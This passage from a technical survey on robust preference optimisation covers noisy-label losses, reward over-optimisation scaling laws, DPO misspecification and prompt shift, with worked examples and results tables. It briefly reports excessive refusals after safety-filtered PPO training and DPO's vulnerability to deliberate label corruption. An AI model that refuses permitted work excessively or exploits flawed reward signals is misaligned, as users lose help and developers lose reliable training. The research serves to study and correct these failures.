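Discounting can also erase real preferences. If 60% of people prefer answer A, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the policy's implicit reward favours A as much as possible, as it would be if everyone did. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly to protect minority views. Discounting can also treat correct labels on rare or difficult cases as mistakes when the policy has not yet learned them.

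Nishimori and colleagues extend the guarantee for symmetric losses to errors that are more common in one direction, but only if every error rate is below 50%. Their example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's does not meet this condition, because the annotator is wrong on every pair in which GPT-3.5's answer is better.

### Correcting and softening labels

A label that is probably backwards still contains information, since reversing it would make it useful. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use this idea to sort pairs during training:

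1. Compute m for each pair, subtract its recent average and divide by its recent standard deviation.
2. Turn the result into three weights that add up to 1. A high value favours "clean", a low value favours "flip", and a value near zero favours "tie".
3. Mix three losses in those proportions: the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that keeps the two implicit rewards close together.
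4. Blend the mixture with ordinary DPO. Training starts with DPO alone, and the correction has little influence on pairs where no weight clearly dominates.

Flip weights matter most. Removing them lowered the average win rate against DPO on four tests from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie weights lowered it only to 57.6%. With 20% injected flips, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, so the weights help identify flipped pairs but make many errors. One reason for the errors may be the standardisation, which also pushes a pair towards "flip" when the policy ranks it correctly but by less than the average margin, unless the starting weights offset this.

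Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to choose a weight for each preference pair. They show that if flipped labels reduce a 90% preference for one answer to 74%, labels favoring that answer need 3.2 times the weight of labels favoring the other to restore the original preference. The right ratios are unknown in practice, so the network learns weights that keep the policy's preferences stable when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. The method needs no verified labels, but a policy that always prefers the longer answer would pass this consistency test perfectly.

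If several people have judged each pair, a developer can train on how their votes split. The DPO-PRO method, from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), starts from the share q of judgements that favour an answer and shifts it by up to √(ρ × q × (1 − q)) in whichever direction raises the loss. If ρ is 0.1 and four out of five votes favour an answer, the target for that answer is 67% when the policy already favours it and 93% when the policy favours the other. The policy can therefore become confident only where people agree. DPO-PRO does not adjust unanimous pairs, so it is identical to DPO on data with one label per pair.

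### What the tests found

Liang and colleagues flipped labels at random in three datasets and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on each. With 20% of labels flipped, DPO fell 14.4 points, from 56.8% to 42.4%, on forum-post summaries with Llama 2. The other five pairs of dataset and model lost between 1.5 and 6.2 points. The table counts how often each method beat DPO trained on the same labels.

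| Added flips | cDPO beat DPO | rDPO beat DPO | ROPO beat DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 20% | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 40% | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The results for rDPO fit the theory well. It does slightly worse than DPO on the original labels, where it probably overcorrects, and helps when many labels are flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, its lead ranged from 0.5 to 10.8 points.

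Much of ROPO's advantage probably doesn't come from handling wrong labels. On summaries with Mistral, it scored 79.0% with no added label flips, 16 points above DPO. Liang and colleagues attribute this to noise already in the original labels. But the gap may also arise because ROPO trains the policy to prefer the dataset's answers to its own, and the summary test measures how often the policy beats the dataset's preferred answers. In a more informative test on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, DPO scored 82.7%. Changing only the loss raised that to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding resampling lowered it slightly to 87.7%.

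Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF. With the original labels, DPO ranked 63.6% of held-out pairs correctly and Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% correctly. When the team flipped 40% of the labels, accuracy was 55.2% for DPO and 58.8% for Dr. DPO. Yet Dr. DPO's win rate was higher with the flipped labels, at 61.7% compared with 56.7%. This is harder to interpret, because flipping labels adds no information about what people want. The flips may have reduced overfitting, but the 5-point rise could equally be variation between runs.

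In Kim and colleagues' public health task, the language model turns an instruction, such as prioritising young mothers with low incomes, into a formula for allocating a limited number of phone calls from health workers. GPT-4o mini labelled the training pairs and judged the results. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), by the same team, repeats the task with a smaller model. The table shows win rates, with ρ at 0.1 for DPO-PRO.

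| Task and model | Flips | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health, Llama 3 8B | none | 55.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| Public health, Llama 3 8B | 30% | 45.0 | 54.8 | 63.9 |
| Public health, Phi-3 mini | none | 15.4 | 15.9 | 17.7 |
| Public health, Phi-3 mini | 30% | 13.8 | 12.1 | 14.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 mini | none | 43.8 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 mini | 30% | 36.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 |
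| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 mini | 60% | 27.0 | 25.5 | 28.0 |

With Llama, plain DPO beat the robust methods by at least 15 points on the original labels and lost to them by about 10 to 19 points when 30% of the labels were flipped. Neither effect clearly appeared with the smaller model, which weakens the evidence that robust methods hurt on clean data and help on noisy data. The 60% row is poor evidence about robustness because more than half of those labels are wrong, so a method can do better simply by learning less from them.

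Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO with up to 30% of labels flipped, using the 80 Vicuna prompts. Its win rate against a DPO model trained on unflipped labels was 66.9% with 5% of labels flipped, 71.3% with 20% and 61.9% with 30%. ROPO scored 55.6%, 65.0% and 56.9%, and Dr. DPO fell from 51.3% to 33.8%. With 80 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, which may explain why PLC-DPO and ROPO did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%.

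Across a wider set of 57 comparisons, PLC-DPO averaged 60.5% against DPO, and the next-best method, rDPO, averaged 55.5%. The paper credits rDPO to researchers other than those who proposed the debiased loss, so it may be a different method with a similar name. ROPO did almost as well as PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback (59.6% against 60.7%), but averaged 46.7% overall and fell to 12.7% in its worst case. A method can evidently beat DPO on one dataset and do much worse than it on another. Most of these scores come from a Skywork reward model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged responses to 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO and ROPO were nearly level, at 56.8% and 56.5%.

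Together, the tests give little reason to use cDPO. They support rDPO when flips are frequent and the developer can estimate their rate, and they support the sigmoid-type losses in a somewhat wider range of cases. Plain DPO remains a reasonable choice for labels that annotators have already checked.

### Why random flips are a poor stand-in for human error

Nearly all of these tests create wrong labels by flipping them at random. Random flips are as likely to affect obvious pairs as close ones, so they produce many absurd labels, such as a preference for gibberish over a good answer. The rest of the data contradicts these labels, so a loss can easily reduce their influence. Human mistakes cluster on close pairs, where wrong labels are harder to distinguish from right ones.

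The best remedy depends on whether wrong labels are random or concentrated on close pairs. Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs, and all three did similar damage to the win rate at the same noise rate. Discarding pairs whose answers had similar scores consistently helped against the noise on close pairs, even though a typical threshold removed over half the data. It did nothing against random flips, so a test using only random flips would have missed its benefit. The filter used the same gold reward model that defined the correct labels, an advantage it would not have in practice. Stronger KL penalties and higher dropout did not help against any of the three kinds of noise.

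Human errors can also be biased in the same direction. Suppose the longer answer is better in 500 of 1,000 pairs and annotators get 200 labels wrong. If the errors are random, about 100 favour the longer answer and 100 the shorter, so the labels show no overall preference for length. If all 200 favour the longer answer, it wins 700 of the 1,000 labels. The error rate is 20% in both cases, but in the second the policy can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Methods that flag labels inconsistent with the rest will miss these errors, because they fit the overall pattern.

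Flip tests also rarely start from clean data. If a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels were already random errors, flipping 20% of all labels at random would leave (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 30% of the signal, the same as flipping 35% of the labels in a clean dataset. Flip tests also can't measure how a method handles differences in taste. On the MultiPref dataset, where several people judged each pair, PLC-DPO's average tie weight was 0.08 on unanimous pairs and 0.10 on pairs that most people called a tie. The weight is higher on ties, as it should be, but the difference is hardly enough to separate disputed pairs from settled ones.

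A better test would use real labeling mistakes. A developer could pay for ordinary labels on a few thousand pairs, have experts check them, and train one model on each set of labels. The developer could then measure how much of the gap between the two models a robust loss closes.

### PPO, DPO and deliberate corruption

These tests modify DPO and omit PPO, so they cannot show which is more robust to wrong labels. In theory, random flips should affect both in much the same way, because PPO's reward model is trained with the same logistic loss. With 20% of labels flipped, a true reward difference of 1 is learned as about 0.57, and a difference of 3 as about 1.2. The best policy depends on the reward divided by β, so a developer can offset some of this shrinkage by lowering β, but that also magnifies errors in the reward. When Wu and colleagues lowered β for DPO on data with 40% flips, the results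 were still worse than with unflipped labels.

A 2024 comparison found that PPO and DPO were about equally robust when 10% of the data was corrupted at random, but that DPO was more vulnerable to deliberate corruption. This may be because DPO trains the policy directly on each label, whereas in two-stage RLHF a bad label affects the policy only through the reward model. These results come from a single comparison and may not hold for other models and datasets.

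Two-stage RLHF also gives a developer an extra chance to catch the problem, by testing the reward model on trusted labels before any policy trains on it. With either method, the risk is greatest when anyone can contribute labels, as with anonymous volunteers or public datasets. Having trusted people relabel a random sample will reveal widespread errors but can easily miss a few deliberate ones, so it also helps to record who supplied each label and limit how many labels each contributor can add.

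## Over-optimisation, uneven data and new prompts

A policy can get worse during preference training even if every label is correct. The labelled pairs contain only a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give, and each update also changes the probability of answers that nobody has judged.

### True reward rises, then falls

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would be expensive, because they would have to rate the policy's answers at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, so every label was correct by definition. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised answers against them, and tracked the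 gold score.

They optimised with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Both methods raised the gold score at first and later lowered it, even as the learned reward kept climbing. The fitted curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

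The constant a sets how fast quality improves early on, and b sets how soon the improvement reverses. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of 1 for a and 0.2 for b, choosing the best of 4 answers raises quality by 0.67. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. The team chose the formula for best-of-n quality using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

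Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the training pairs. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the labelled data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. Random error in the learned reward cannot explain the fall. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both were normally distributed, half of any gain in score would be real on average, so true reward would still rise, but half as fast as the score.

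In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, not on the size of the KL penalty. A larger penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, a developer can use β to avoid overshooting the peak but not to raise it. The peak's position also depends on the method. PPO diverges far more than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so the two need different divergence limits.

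### More labels raise the peak slowly

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that number, more labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many labels raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same labels did not change it. This threshold was found with GPT-3 models, and newer models may need fewer labels.

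Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most:

σ × √( 2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so it does not help to add labels when the policy barely moves or to optimise further when labels are scarce. Ten times as many labels support about 2.3 more units of divergence. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), it would rise by 15% from 1,000 to 10,000 labels and by another 12% from 10,000 to 100,000.

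To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and fitted significantly worse only for the larger reward models.

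The result is more reliable for the general shape of the curve than for choosing how many labels to collect. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so about 10,000 labels covered only 34 prompts, and a dataset with 10,000 different prompts might behave differently. Training ran for only one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest, so longer training may account for some of the improvement. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers instead of training a policy.

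Collecting fresh labels can also raise the peak. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total movement d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the true reward. Four rounds would therefore add twice as much as two. The calculation assumes that every round's reward model is equally good, which may not hold if a team has to split a fixed number of labels between rounds.

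### The same pattern in direct methods

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC that compares implicit rewards, each with seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. The PPO formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

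Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weak KL constraints performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so stopping there would have produced better models than training on all the labels. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO moved less far from the reference policy and its performance declined less, as its fixed target would suggest. Correcting the loss for answer length did not prevent the decline.

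Training statistics do not reliably show when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was closely related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship between accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. A developer therefore has to save several checkpoints, generate answers from each, and have people or a reliable judge compare them. The experiments did not vary dataset size, so they do not show whether DPO or PPO over-optimises sooner when labels are scarce.

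### When most comparisons involve the wrong pair

An uneven mix of comparisons can mislead DPO even with unlimited labels and perfect training. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct an example with one prompt and three answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number, t, and gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities proportional to:

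e^t, e^(−t), 1

At the start, t is 0, each answer has a probability of one third, and the average reward is 2. The policy is misspecified because it cannot make answer 1 more likely without making answer 2, the best answer, less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1, and the difference in DPO's implicit reward works out as β × t. The loss is therefore lowest when β × t is about 1. With β at 10, t is 0.1, and the probabilities of the three answers become 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. The average reward falls to:

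0.367 × 2 + 0.301 × 3 + 0.332 × 1 = 1.97

DPO has learned the difference between answers 1 and 3 correctly, but the policy now favours answer 1 over answer 2. Other mixes of comparisons, also with β at 10, give different results.

| Training | t | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly answers 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 1.97 |
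| DPO, mostly answers 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 32% | 35% | 33% | 2.02 |
| DPO, mostly answers 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 27% | 40% | 33% | 2.07 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally | −0.04 | 32% | 35% | 33% | 2.01 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −0.05 | 32% | 35% | 33% | 2.02 |

DPO has the highest average reward when most comparisons are between answers 2 and 3, but it moves too far from the reference model under the shared objective. Its KL penalty is about 0.13, while its average reward rises by 0.07.

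The loss is only 0.03 because β is so large. With β at 0.1, a more usual setting, the same calculation gives a t of 10. The policy then gives answer 1 almost every time, for a reward of 2, while RLHF with the true rewards would give answer 2 almost every time, for a reward of nearly 3.

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO fits its implicit reward to the true preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The weights matter only when the policy can't match every pair, in which case it matches the common pairs at the expense of the rare ones. IPO and other direct methods can have the same problem, because they also fit the policy to whichever pairs are in the data.

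A reward model that can score each answer independently avoids this trade-off. Even 100 comparisons between answers 2 and 3 would measure their difference with a standard error of about 0.3, enough to identify answer 2 as the best. But two-stage RLHF still depends on the mix of pairs. If no comparison involved answer 2, its score would be a guess. The excessive refusals that Xu and colleagues saw after PPO training on filtered safety data had a similar cause.

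### AuxDPO

Collecting a more even mix of comparisons would solve the problem in this example, but a developer working with an existing dataset may not have that option. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds two trainable numbers to each labelled pair, one for each answer. These offsets, δ_A and δ_B, stand for the part of a preference that the policy cannot express. With m as the difference in implicit reward, the loss is:

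−log σ( m + δ_A − δ_B ) + λ × ‖ average of δ × ∇ log π_ref ‖²

The second term, weighted by λ, penalises offsets for effects the policy could have produced by changing its own parameters. Without this penalty, the offsets could fit every label by themselves and the policy would learn nothing.

In the three-answer example, a small increase in t raises the log-probability of answer 1 relative to answer 3 and lowers that of answer 2 by the same amount. The second term is therefore zero only if answers 1 and 2 have equal offsets. Training can raise both offsets by 1.5 relative to answer 3's, but the policy has to produce the one-point gap between answers 1 and 2. This gives a t of −0.05, the same value as under RLHF.

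The proof that AuxDPO matches RLHF assumes a large β and unlimited data. A large network has far more weights than there are labelled answers, so the exact constraint would usually force every offset to zero. The practical version, which the proof does not cover, therefore applies the penalty to one batch at a time and keeps the offsets from vanishing.

The team compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalises the policy if the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference policy. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The team trained one set of models on UltraFeedback and the other on pairs made from MMLU-Pro's own questions.

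| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

UltraFeedback contains few of the facts that MMLU-Pro tests, so much of the gain in the first row probably comes from better use of existing knowledge or from answering in the expected format. A separate measure was how often the model gives the better of two answers the higher score, and AuxDPO beat DPO on it in all 12 comparisons across three models. Its advantage was especially large when the team trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which supports the explanation that limited policies are the problem. The experiments had no PPO baseline, so it is unclear whether AuxDPO comes close to RLHF in practice.

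### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred answer often falls along with that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues point out that part of this fall is unavoidable if the reference policy has already learned to imitate the preferred answers. Suppose it gives each of two equally good answers half the time, and both appear equally often as preferred answers in the data. If training shifts the policy to 80% and 20%, the average change in log-probability is:

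0.5 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.5 × log(0.2/0.5) = −0.22

The average has fallen, but the policy still gives a good answer every time. Any movement away from the reference lowers the average, because the average change equals minus a KL divergence and so can never be positive.

A second cause is more worrying. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two labelled answers, so both can lose probability to an unlabelled answer that may be much worse.

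Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how one update changes the probability of any other answer when only the model's output layer is trained. Their formula implies a third cause, which is that lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the same words in similar contexts, including in the preferred answer. If the two answers share much of their wording, this can outweigh the update's direct increase in the preferred answer's probability.

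Rafailov and colleagues studied the problem in a small artificial task, in which a policy chooses among three options at each step. They first trained the policy to imitate the preferred sequence, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single preference pair. With all three losses, both sequences in the pair became less likely, and substantial probability moved to other sequences.

In the language-model experiments, the win rate first improved and then declined as held-out preferred answers became less likely. A moderate fall in this likelihood is therefore a normal part of DPO training, and is a concern only if the quality of newly generated answers also falls.

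The problem mainly affects pairwise losses with no term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability, such as DPO, IPO and SimPO. RRHF, PRO and ORPO include an SFT term that does this. PPO samples its own answers, so the reward model scores any new kind of answer that becomes common, though the score may be wrong. DPOP directly targets the fall in the preferred answer's probability, but it beat DPO in only 8 of 12 comparisons in the ranking tests by Gopalan and colleagues.

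### Scoring answers with unfamiliar wording

A reward model and a DPO policy can generalise differently even when they learn from the same pairs with the same logistic loss. Razin and colleagues compared explicit reward models, which add a scoring layer to a language model, with the implicit reward that DPO uses. In one experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. The researchers then reworded the answers without changing their meaning.

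| Answers | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Reworded, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

At 2% accuracy, the implicit reward ranked almost every reworded pair backwards, which is far worse than guessing. An explicit reward model scores its internal representation of the whole answer, and language models tend to give similar representations to answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward instead adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens. When training makes "yes" more likely at some point in an answer, it takes probability from other words that could go there, including "certainly". Making "no" less likely can raise the probability of "never".

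The experiment is an extreme case because it used only four preferred and four rejected answers for all the prompts. In a more realistic test, the team trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, with three seeds each. Explicit rewards were usually more accurate on ordinary test pairs and on answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. But implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which differ from the training data in subject as well as wording.

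The results also bear on the theory that two-stage training wins because judging is easier to learn than generating. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. A solution is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, but the policy that defined the implicit reward generated no correct routes. Such a policy is no use to people who need good answers, but it shows that a policy can learn to judge without learning to generate. The difficulty of generating therefore does not by itself make an implicit reward inaccurate.

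The weakness matters most to developers who use a DPO policy to label new answers or to choose which pairs to label. An explicit reward model is safer for those jobs if the wording may change, and developers should test both on a new subject.

### Training for shifted prompts

Distributionally robust training prepares a model for data somewhat different from its training set by minimising the worst loss over a range of plausible changes. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies this idea to DPO in three ways. It gives more weight to groups of examples with high losses, which helps if the mix of users changes. It also makes small changes to the numerical representation of each prompt, in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains on the result. Finally, it allows for changed preferences by adding a penalty of ρ × m whenever the difference in implicit reward, m, is positive. For pairs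 that the policy already ranks correctly, the resulting loss is the same as the smoothed loss in cDPO.

The team tested small Qwen and Llama models on pairs built from short texts that express emotions. To simulate new prompts, they replaced words with synonyms. In the combined test, they also changed the mix of groups and the preferences. The table shows ranking accuracy, first on average and then for the worst of six groups. Dr. DPO is the method for noisy labels described earlier, and WDPO allows for changes in the data as a whole.

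| Model and method | Original data | Reworded prompts | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, DPO | 86.9 / 77.8 | 83.2 / 77.0 | 82.6 / 76.4 |
| Qwen 0.5B, TPO | 87.0 / 85.1 | 85.5 / 82.6 | 85.3 / 79.9 |
| Llama 1B, DPO | 88.8 / 86.2 | 87.8 / 85.4 | 87.4 / 82.6 |
| Llama 1B, Dr. DPO | 84.2 / 81.0 | 83.7 / 81.0 | 85.5 / 79.1 |
| Llama 1B, WDPO | 87.5 / 84.2 | 87.8 / 85.8 | 86.7 / 81.2 |

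TPO helped the worst-served group most, raising its accuracy on reworded prompts by 5.6 points with Qwen. It also raised that group's accuracy by 7.3 points on the original data, so the gain is not specific to unfamiliar prompts. Jian and Yang report that TPO also had the best average accuracy with Llama, but the other robust methods' results are a reason for caution. Dr. DPO was less accurate than plain DPO in every Llama test, and WDPO beat plain DPO only for the worst group on reworded prompts, by 0.4 points.

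The team also trained larger Llama models on general preferences and tested them on standard benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at following precise instructions rose from 75.4% with DPO to between 77.5% and 79.6% with TPO, depending on ρ. Scores on the other five benchmarks changed by at most 1.4 points.

A request for code is a harder test than swapped synonyms if the model's training pairs contained no code. Two-stage RLHF can at least train on unlabelled coding prompts, but its reward model may score the answers badly. For both two-stage and direct training, the most direct remedy is to label some pairs for each kind of request that users are likely to send. At $1 to $10 per label, 500 coding pairs would cost $500 to $5,000, and holding back 100 of them for testing would show whether the reward model or policy can rank answers to coding requests.
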